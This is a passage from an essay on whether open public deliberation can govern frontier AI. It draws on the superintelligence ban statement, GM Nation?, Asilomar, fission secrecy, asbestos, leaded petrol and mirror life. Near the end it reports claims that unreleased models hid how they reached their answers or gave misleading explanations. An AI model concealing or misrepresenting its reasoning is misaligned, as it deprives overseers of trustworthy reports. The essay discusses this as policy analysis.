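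The one-sentence Statement does not name anyone to measure either condition. Scientific consensus involves at least two thresholds, the share of scientists who must agree and the level of risk they must agree on. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction at 10% or more. If "safely" meant a risk below 10%, then about 62% of them already thought AI safe enough, a majority but hardly a consensus. If it meant a risk below one in a million, very few would think so. And if 95% of scientists must agree, any group slightly larger than 5% could block consensus, as each of the 20 laboratories could block publication when all of them had to agree.

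Someone must also decide who counts as a scientist. Many of the people who know the most about frontier models work for the companies that want to release them, and some outside experts have spent years arguing for a ban.

Public buy-in is no easier to measure. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), cites the institute's own poll of Americans, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the other 95% include people who were unsure and people who might accept a race under light rules. If the institute ran the poll that decided whether to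 lift the ban, opponents of the ban would have good reason to object, as would its supporters if OpenAI ran the poll.

The boundary problem also applies here. A superintelligence built in California could kill people everywhere, so the relevant public is presumably the whole world, but nobody has a procedure for getting the world's consent. A company could also manufacture public support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, remembers people at the company saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or the public would not let them build it.

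Signatories interpreted the text differently. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, said it was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban.

Dean Ball thought this vagueness was the main fault. He argued that any version precise enough to enforce would be unpleasant to sign, because it would need a global body with enormous power. He worried especially about the "until" clause, because he could not see how researchers would show a system was safe if they were not allowed to work on it. Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and then look for a plan. Tegmark compared the Statement to early demands to ban child labour, whose supporters had not yet defined "child" or "labour".

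Tegmark's comparison works as a defence of signing. Campaigners do not need to draft a statute, and politicians may have learned something from the 30,000 signatures. The comparison is a weaker defence of the two conditions. Parliaments could eventually set a minimum age in child labour law and inspectors could check it, whereas nobody yet knows how to check that a superintelligence would be controllable. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment even in much weaker models.

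*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplies some of the missing detail. It proposes a treaty that would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 calculations and require approval for those above 10^22. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last perhaps decades, and they acknowledge that it would sacrifice useful AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Inspectors could enforce a limit on calculations, which answers part of Ball's objection. But the United States and China would then be judging whether the public had consented, and China does not hold competitive elections.

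### Consultation as display

Participants in the GM Nation? debate suspected that the government had already made up its mind. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) quotes the official report's summary of their view, that the debate was "only a camouflage". Hagan's *Public debate or PR stunt?* reports that eleven government advisers had called the original budget of £250,000 derisory and warned beforehand that people might see the exercise as public relations. The government later doubled the budget.

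The American planner Sherry Arnstein gave this criticism its classic form in a 1969 article, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Her ladder runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and she placed consultation near the middle, as a form of tokenism. She thought officials who asked people for their opinions without giving them any power could claim to have considered everyone while changing nothing. OpenAI's project is open to the same criticism, since the company chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which to accept.

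Advice can matter without being binding. A binding vote among volunteers would have been a poor way to settle GM policy, and elected ministers, unlike the 36,500 people who filled in questionnaires, are accountable for the result. On Arnstein's ladder, more power for participants is always better, but this is doubtful when they are unrepresentative or the decision affects people who are absent.

This reply works only if the advice could have changed the outcome. Officials can make that believable by announcing beforehand which choices are still open and what sort of answer would change their minds, and by explaining any rejections afterwards. OpenAI did part of this when it published its data and gave reasons for some rejections. Beckett explained her decision to Parliament in detail, but nobody had settled in advance how the debate would inform it.

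### "Universal" reason and human dignity

*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, raises a deeper objection to the ideal of reasoned discussion. It argues that the inequalities of colonial rule survive in how people build and use AI, and that the values powerful countries call universal are often their own. One of its examples is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which tried out its methods in elections in Nigeria and Kenya before using them in Britain and the United States. Companies also hire low-paid workers in poorer countries to label the data AI systems learn from, and those workers have little say in what the systems are for.

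The founding texts support the historical part of this charge. Kant wrote elsewhere that humanity reached its greatest perfection in the white race. Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, restricted the argument of *On Liberty* to societies he considered mature enough for free discussion, and called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improved them. So two of the writers who did most to defend open debate assumed that most of the world was not ready for it.

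One reply is that excluded people have often used universal principles against those who betrayed those principles. In 1852 the former slave Frederick Douglass asked white Americans what their Declaration of Independence meant to a slave, and his speech was powerful because he took the declaration's principles seriously. On this view, the fault lay in applying the principles to too few people. That answers critics who would abandon universal reason altogether, but Mohamed and colleagues have a more practical demand. They want people in poorer countries to help choose the problems and teach the developers, instead of commenting on a nearly finished system. Someone who accepts Mill's argument should agree, because the people he excluded were best placed to notice what was wrong with his assumptions about them.

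Religious critics doubt that any procedure, however inclusive, is enough to guide AI. Pope Leo XIV, who took his name partly from Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution, addressed AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026). It draws on Catholic social teaching, which holds that technology should serve the dignity of every person and the common good. If so, some uses of AI would be wrong even if a well-informed majority of the world voted for them.

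Many defenders of the Enlightenment could accept this. Kant held that people have a dignity beyond any price, and he tried to derive it from reason rather than revelation. Constitutions protect some rights from majorities for similar reasons. Yet people who agree about dignity can disagree about whether giving a lonely old man a robot companion respects or insults his dignity. He may have a view, and an official who wants to protect his dignity could start by asking him.

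## What earlier technologies show about precaution and openness

A society should decide about a technology through open debate and wide consultation only if it can correct its mistakes, or avoid the ones it couldn't correct. History offers some evidence about whether societies can do this. Scientists and governments have combined openness and restraint in different ways for gene splicing, nuclear fission, industrial poisons and, most recently, a kind of bacterium that nobody has made yet.

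### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, so Bob Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, telephoned to object. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that Berg first dismissed the worry but gave up the experiment after talking to colleagues.

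Other researchers soon found easier ways to splice genes. In July 1974 Berg and a group of leading biologists published an open letter in Science and Nature. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), the biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that combined DNA from animal viruses with DNA able to infect bacteria. They also called for an international meeting. Nobody had evidence of harm, only a plausible account of how it could happen. The pause met Kant's condition for a restrictive order, because it was temporary and anyone could criticise it in print.

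Some Europeans distrusted the proposal. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zurich, recalled a colleague who suspected that the Americans would continue exploring their early results while the moratorium kept everyone else out. Any leader in a field who proposes a pause invites this suspicion.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025), about 140 scientists discussed the safety of the research, largely behind closed doors. Nearly a third came from outside the United States. They agreed that most work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based largely on these discussions. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment,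 from P1 for the safest work to P4 for the most dangerous. Researchers could add protection by using bacterial strains unlikely to spread to people.

The NIH later relaxed many of the rules. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) judge that the fears of 1975 were greatly overstated, but they still call the process a remarkable success that led to human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops.

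There may have been no disaster because the precautions worked or because the danger was always small. After the rules loosened, researchers did far more gene splicing with weaker precautions and no epidemic followed, so the danger was probably small. The pause may therefore have prevented very little harm. It was still reasonable, because it delayed only a few kinds of experiment, for less than a year, and gave researchers time to learn how serious the danger was, which they could not have known in 1974.

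### What the organisers left off the agenda

The organisers of Asilomar refused to discuss biological warfare, the most serious danger anyone raised there. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, said that gene splicing might be the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with it. One of the working groups had just written that military uses were perhaps the greatest hazard and that a treaty should forbid them. The organisers left this out of the draft conclusions. Baltimore explained that some participants saw the issue as a philosophical question about the right to free inquiry. After repeated protests, Berg offered a vaguer sentence, saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available, and nearly everyone accepted it.

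By the time of the Asilomar meeting in 1975, the Soviet Union had begun a secret programme, known as FERMENT, to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA. Cobb points out that Matthew Meselson was not at the meeting, although he was an expert on bacterial genetics who had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon American biological weapons in 1969. Meselson might have forced a discussion of biological weapons, but this probably would not have changed what the Soviet Union did. The Soviet government signed the treaty banning biological weapons, which came into effect a month after the meeting, and secretly broke it. The treaty still has no inspection system, though more attention from biologists in 1975 might have created some pressure for one.

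The organisers also left out the ethics of altering human beings. Scientists, philosophers and theologians had argued about cloning and eugenics throughout the 1960s, and Brandt describes how Asilomar narrowed this debate to laboratory safety. In Jasanoff's terms, the organisers chose the frame, and its narrowness probably made it possible for 140 people to agree in four days. But the wider fears remained, and they resurfaced in an especially bitter form in West Germany in the 1980s.

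### A citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper and held public hearings. He had long enjoyed fighting the university, but he also represented people who lived beside factories and laboratories. He asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most crowded cities in the country.

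*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes how the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work and appointed an Experimental Review Board of local residents, including clerical workers, doctors, a former mayor and leaders of neighbourhood groups. The board worked like a jury and required the research to be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". Although nobody could have met that standard literally, the board recommended in January 1977 that P3 research go ahead, with more safeguards than the NIH required. The council made the board's advice law, banned P4 work and set up a permanent committee to supervise the laboratories.

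The board had more power than the participants in Britain's GM Nation? debate, and it used its power moderately. Without the board, the council, which had considered banning the research outright, might well have done so. But the rules made some research harder. Baltimore, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that the city forbade research that the NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow space in other laboratories until their own was ready, and the chemist Walter Gilbert did important experiments at a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared delays at home.

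### Did the rules help the industry?

Greater Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and Scheffler argues that local rules helped it grow. The evidence comes mainly from two companies that were looking for laboratory sites.

Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980, although the city's rules were stricter than elsewhere in the country. One of its vice-presidents wrote that the battle there was over, while surrounding towns were still uncertain. When Biogen applied, it emerged that the city had accidentally repealed its rules two years earlier. The company then helped write new ones. It accepted fees, inspections and health checks for its staff, but it fought a proposal for annual permit reviews, which could have closed an expensive plant at any time. The council passed the new rules in 1981 by eight votes to one, with an annual inspection in place of the permit review.

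The Genetics Institute first tried Somerville, which is next to Cambridge and had no rules. Two hundred alarmed residents came to a meeting, and the city would not issue a permit. The company then tried Boston, where hundreds more people turned out and the company waited while the council wrote an ordinance. It moved to Cambridge in 1982.

Banks and landlords also had a stake in local approval. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to other uses, so lenders worried that protests might stop its use. They asked Cambridge for documents proving that the city had approved a company. The industry's association later urged other towns to copy the Cambridge rules, and by 2024 ninety communities in the area had rules of their own.

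This does not prove that regulation caused the industry's growth. Biogen and the Genetics Institute wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and a large industry also grew in the San Francisco Bay Area, where companies looked for towns with lax rules. Two-thirds of the Massachusetts companies surveyed in 1990 still worried that local regulation would be an obstacle. The contrast between Cambridge and Somerville is better evidence because the neighbouring cities are almost equally close to the universities. It supports the narrower conclusion that once the public is alarmed, a company may do better under strict, settled rules than under none. However, the debate that produced the rules also caused some of the alarm.

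### Secrecy about fission

Nuclear physicists faced a danger that was easier to foresee and had much less time. In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence from Berlin that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, saw at once that if each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, a bomb might be possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists in Britain, France and America keep such results to themselves. His colleague Enrico Fermi thought this was against the spirit of science but agreed to hold back a paper.

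Joliot-Curie's group published its first evidence of the extra neutrons in March. When Szilard's allies sent a formal proposal, the group replied that it was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported similar work. On 22 April Nature published the group's estimate that each split released 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Within days, scientists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to the German authorities about the possible uses of uranium, including explosives. Joliot-Curie's refusal also ended the Americans' restraint, since they saw little point in hiding what the Paris group was publishing. The group least worried about publishing had decided for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

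Secrecy worked better after the war began. In 1940 an American committee under the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journals to send it papers on fission, and it held back the sensitive ones. Szilard had already persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and is therefore suitable for a reactor. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many, probably because his sample was impure. The German programme relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a Norwegian plant that the Allies attacked.

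Many writers have concluded that Fermi's silence denied the Germans a reactor. Some historians doubt this, because another German physicist had identified the impurities in the graphite and the army seems to have thought that a pure enough supply would cost too much. Even with a reactor, Germany could not have built a bomb without an industrial effort that it never made. So secrecy may have slowed the German programme but probably did not decide the outcome.

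In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, inferred from this secrecy that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies then supplied many of the details. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those works reach different conclusions about secrecy. Katja Grace found that Szilard's push for secrecy had at best limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord concluded from the spying that an AI project with wartime security would still leak its main ideas, and that its rivals would stay close behind.

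### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted governments to do the opposite of what Szilard had asked of scientists. His argument ran roughly as follows.

1. No country can keep the science of the bomb to itself for long.
2. Governments that cannot see what their rivals are doing will assume the worst and build weapons of their own.
3. No agreement to control the weapons can work unless each side can check what the other is doing.
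4. So countries must open themselves to one another, and the country with the lead should offer this before the race begins.

In 1944 Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union that the bomb project existed. Churchill was hostile, and in September the two leaders agreed to keep the secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Bohr made his case publicly in an open letter to the United Nations on 9 June 1950, calling for an "open world" where people and information could move freely between countries. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb just over nine months earlier, and North Korea invaded the South sixteen days after the letter.

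The timing was bad, but the proposal also asked much more of Stalin than of the United States. He would have had to give up the censorship and closed borders on which his rule depended, while the United States would have given up some military secrets. The Americans had tried another route in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. According to one explanation that Hatz reports, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only in the 1960s, when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from anyone else.

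The Americans would have lost little by telling Stalin about the project in 1944, because he already knew about it from his spies. For the same reason, telling him might have achieved little beyond showing good faith to a man who seldom trusted it. Bohr's third premise has held up better than his plan. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors visit each other's missile sites, and verification has been central to arms control since then.

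### Asbestos and leaded petrol

Governments had good evidence that asbestos was dangerous but acted slowly. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that the sharp, glass-like particles in asbestos dust were injuring workers. A government study in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the workers it examined. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931, but they covered only part of the industry and inspectors rarely prosecuted anyone. By 1960 researchers had linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that can appear decades after exposure, even in people who had only lived near a mine. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, and mesothelioma still kills more than 2,000 people there every year. According to a Dutch estimate that the European Environment Agency quoted in 2001, a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims.

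Leaded petrol is a harder case for defenders of open debate, because its dangers were debated in public. General Motors began selling petrol with a lead additive in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning and dozens more fell ill. The manufacturer suspended sales, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a public conference. Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Industry speakers, one of whom called the additive a gift of God, replied that nobody had shown this.

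A committee of experts then spent seven months studying about 250 men who worked with cars. It found no good reason for a ban but warned that harm might appear after longer use. It asked the government to keep investigating, but the government did not. For the next forty years the lead industry paid for most of the research, and its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, insisted that critics must prove harm before anyone restricted the product. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. A 2022 study by Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Engineers knew in the 1920s that alcohol would also stop knocking, so an early ban need not have held back the car.

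The critics of 1925 had a public venue and used it well, but they lacked evidence independent of the industry and a government willing to keep investigating after the conference ended. Longino's conditions for useful criticism include uptake as well as a public venue, and having a venue does not guarantee uptake.

### How many alarms were false?

Cases like asbestos suggest that governments should heed early warnings, but some warnings are wrong. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected hazard and later evidence had shown that the action was unnecessary.

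Only four of the 88 cases met the test: the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and measures in 1971 against a maize disease that did not return as feared. In most of the other cases the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or no government had acted on the alarm.

The result is embarrassing for the people who compiled the lists, since they presumably chose the examples they thought were clearest. But 4 in 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because the 88 cases are not a random sample of all precautionary decisions, and unsettled cases may later turn out to be false alarms.

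The definition also leaves out the most important way precaution can do harm, which is by overreacting to a real danger. Nuclear power carries a real risk, so closing reactors would not count as a false alarm even if coal replaced them and killed more people. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. They could calculate this because the reactors had existed. When a rule stops an invention before anyone builds it, nobody can count the people it would have saved, so those losses are missing from Hansen and Tickner's list and would be missing from any other.

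### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of most of them, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, some of which are useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) says scientists might be able to make one in ten to thirty years.

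Until recently, creating mirror life was an attractive goal. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis had proposed it as a safe system for experiments and industry because it would not interact with other living things. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $3 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Open Philanthropy began funding the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt the same year to study biological dangers, including mirror life.

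In December 2024, a group of scientists published a warning in Science, with a 299-page technical report. The group included two Nobel laureates and, as Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes, recipients of the 2019 grant who had changed their minds. They argued that the features thought to make mirror life safe could make it dangerous.

1. Viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably be unable to attack a mirror bacterium.
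2. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it.
3. Most existing antibiotics would have little or no effect on it.
4. So a hardy mirror bacterium that escaped could cause deadly infections in many species, and nobody would be able to recall it.

"Confronting risks of mirror life" concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not pose extraordinary dangers. This puts the burden of proof on the inventor, as the Wingspread statement does.

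Not everyone accepts the argument. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that a mirror bacterium would compete badly and probably not survive well. It would indeed find less to eat, since much natural food has the wrong handedness. The dispute is about whether a lack of enemies would make up for a poor diet, and only making the organism would settle it conclusively. A British government meeting in January 2025 recorded the same difficulty.

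The warning was also an attention hazard, because anyone who wanted a terrible weapon could learn from it where to look. Church had remarked that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work. The case for publishing was that well-meaning scientists were the most likely to build mirror life, and they could not decide against it without hearing why. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) go further and call secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing", for reasons close to Bohr's. The materials and skills exist in many countries, and governments that hide their work will make their rivals suspicious.

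Meetings followed in Paris, Manchester, Tokyo, Geneva and Singapore. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the group's recommendations in September 2025. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called the risks "extraordinarily high" and asked for a global forum to agree on red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. In July the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The policy does not forbid purely computational design work unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern. Officials acknowledged that stopping privately funded research would need new legislation.

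No binding global ban on creating mirror life exists. Scientists disagree about how early research toward a mirror bacterium should stop, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, because the same techniques also produce useful drugs. More than twenty approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Scientists are also getting closer to being able to make a mirror bacterium. Earlier in 2026, researchers in Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell, of ordinary handedness, that could copy its own genes, grow and divide for a few generations.

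The mirror life case shows that open inquiry does not require a freedom to build everything. Scientists argued about the danger in public, critics replied, and most of the field concluded that it should not build mirror organisms. The decision was easier because a mirror organism offers almost no benefit that mirror molecules do not. Gardiner's hardest condition for precaution, that people care little about the gains they give up, is therefore easy to meet here. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes how informed people often disagreed about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, such as the bird flu work, because they valued the risks and benefits differently.

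### How much the record can prove

People tend to cite historical cases that support their views. Advocates of precaution cite asbestos, and advocates of innovation cite trains and electricity. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* mostly collects warnings that proved right. A fairer test would list every technology that worried a serious expert in, say, 1950 and check what became of each. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale, and such a list would still leave out inventions that never appeared.

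Another error of hindsight is to judge a decision by its result. Neither the biologists who feared recombinant DNA in 1974 nor the experts who tolerated leaded gasoline in 1925 could know that the first would prove mostly harmless and the second very harmful. The experts' decision was worse because they had identified what they did not know, and the government then let leaded gasoline spread for decades without finding out.

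Historians also have to guess what would have happened otherwise. The Dutch estimate for asbestos is fairly solid because researchers know how many people handled it and how often they fell ill. Guesses about a German reactor or a trusting Stalin are less solid because they depend on what a few people might have done.

Hatz argues that analogies between nuclear weapons and AI can be useful even when the two technologies differ. They give people a vocabulary and remind them that governments once seriously considered radical proposals. People can also learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. These are good reasons to study history for ideas, but a policy's past success is evidence that it would work again only if the conditions behind that success are present.

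### Conditions for restraint, and whether AI meets them

Restraint on mirror life has held so far under favourable conditions: the field is small, it has little commercial money in it, and no government is known to be racing to create mirror organisms.

Only a few laboratories had the skills and the ambition to attempt a mirror cell, and many of their leaders joined the warning. Frontier AI is also a fairly small field, though open weights let far more people take part. Its leading developers have reacted to their own fears differently from the mirror-life researchers. Amodei has written at length about the dangers of AI, including the possibility that a sufficiently powerful model could shorten the path to mirror life, and his company continues to build stronger models.

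Little commercial money depends on mirror organisms, because a drug company can sell mirror molecules without making one. AI developers cannot so easily separate the profitable product from the dangerous one, because the general abilities that customers pay for are the ones that cause concern. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence are in effect attempting this separation, since they would keep useful AI and forbid only systems that could overpower people. They face the same dispute about where to draw the line, with much more money at stake on each side. Mirror life may still come under commercial pressure. The biologist John Glass told Noema, in *The Doomsday Organism*, that he could imagine a drug company promising to build a completely safe version.

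Kalra, Crawford and colleagues urge the United States to avoid saying anything that might start a competition between states over mirror life, and to promise not to build it even if it suspects others are doing so. American and Chinese leaders already treat AI as a contest. Most of the scholars in Hatz's review avoid the phrase "arms race" because AI has so many civilian uses, but they accept that a technology race is under way. A government that slowed down alone would fear losing economic as well as military power.

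AI therefore meets the first condition in part and fails the other two. That is a serious obstacle to copying the restraint on mirror life, but it does not make restraint impossible, because one success cannot show which conditions are necessary. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though a large industry profited from them. It helped that manufacturers could develop substitutes and inspectors could count the factories. For AI, the nearest equivalents would be narrower systems that do most of what customers want and a reliable way to track advanced chips.

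The restraint on mirror life has also not yet been put to a hard test. Scientists agreed to give up something that was at least a decade away and hardly anyone needed. The biologists of 1974 gave up experiments they could have done that same week, which was harder, but they expected to resume within months. An AI company that agreed to stop would be giving up a model it already knew how to train, perhaps for many years, while its competitors watched for signs that it had resumed.

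## Why AI is a hard case for public reasoning

The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 had months to argue, and any competent colleague could read the papers under debate. People who debate frontier AI often lack both advantages. AI can also produce results faster than anyone can understand them, and it can change the minds of the people debating it. Each difficulty supports an argument that the Enlightenment ideal does not suit AI.

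### The pace of AI

1. Informed public deliberation takes months or years.
2. The abilities of frontier AI change substantially within months.
3. A decision that rests on outdated facts is likely to be wrong or useless.
4. So public deliberation cannot guide decisions about frontier AI.

Past consultations support premise 1. Britain's debate about GM crops took 16 months from the first workshops to the government's decision, and Ireland took about as long to go from its citizens' assembly to a referendum on abortion.

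There is good recent evidence for premise 2. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their launch, reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyberattack exercise, a simulated company network with no human defenders. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the exercise took five months to design and build, and one model finished it in just over five hours. The exercise was solved the first time the institute used it, but a test is most useful when early models fail it and later ones gradually improve.

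Public consultation has also been too slow for AI. On 8 October an Indian minister promised a consultation paper on AI within a month. In early December officials were still revising it because "there are developments all the time", as one told Hindustan Times (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*), and the public still had nothing to comment on. Even people who value consultation have skipped it. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a declaration about AI that they had written within about a week. The Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement on the same subject, had taken most of a year. Tao (2026) regretted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the medalists had no time for a more consultative process.

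Governments can move quickly when they skip debate. In June 2026, American officials put two Anthropic models under export controls three days after the company released one of them. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. The company could not enforce that, so it withdrew the model from everyone.

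Premise 3 is the argument's weak point. Facts about a particular model go out of date, but many questions citizens care about do not depend on them. People can decide how much risk a company may impose on strangers, or who should pay when an AI system causes damage, before they know what next spring's models can do. A standing institution can then apply those decisions as the facts change. Many central banks already work this way. Politicians set an inflation target that lasts for years, and a committee adjusts interest rates every few weeks.

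Some institutions of this kind exist for AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), and all the major American developers had agreed to take part. A bill before Congress would make such reviews compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that it would give the NSA 30 days to examine a model, extendable by another 30, and let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That rule would stop a slow agency from blocking a model indefinitely, but an overworked agency would end up approving models by default.

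These bodies consist of experts, so they can act quickly but don't consult widely. The German-speaking region of Belgium has tried to combine speed with broad consultation. Since 2019 it has had a permanent citizens' council, made up of people who have already served on a citizens' assembly. The council chooses subjects for new assemblies and follows up their recommendations with the regional parliament. A similar council could review the acceptable level of risk from AI every year instead of starting from nothing after each new model. But the Belgian council deals with subjects such as nursing care and housing, which change far more slowly than AI.

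Another reply is to slow the technology so that institutions can keep up. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a more capable model to help build later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic itself plans to try 14 days. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next advanced model from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Ninety days would be enough for many technical tests but not for a public debate like GM Nation?, so the wait would mainly help institutions that already had their instructions.

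AI therefore moves too fast for anyone to consult the public from scratch about each model. The public can still deliberate ahead of events, unless AI changes so abruptly that the resulting instructions stop making sense. Suppose models began designing much better successors, and a danger nobody had discussed appeared within a single waiting period. A standing body would then have to improvise, and it would be wise to give it the power to stop things while others caught up.

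### Evidence that only insiders hold

1. Critics can find the errors in a claim only if they can examine the evidence for it.
2. Much of the best evidence about frontier AI concerns unreleased models, and companies and security agencies hold it.
3. So outside critics mostly examine older models, or whatever insiders choose to publish.
4. So public criticism cannot find errors about AI as it does in an open science.

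The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts premise 2. It points out that only company staff can use the world's most capable models, and it considers this a loophole in government testing. In November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage. Outsiders can do little to check these claims, because the sources are anonymous and only company staff can try the models.

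In the United States, even the rules for reviewing models are largely secret. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their strongest models for up to 30 days. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. The White House finished the framework on 1 August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the campaign group Protect Democracy filed a month later to obtain the text, the names of the companies and the legal basis. The government soon released 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing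 System*, Conner (2026) complained that outsiders still did not know in mid-October which models the framework covered or who had read it.

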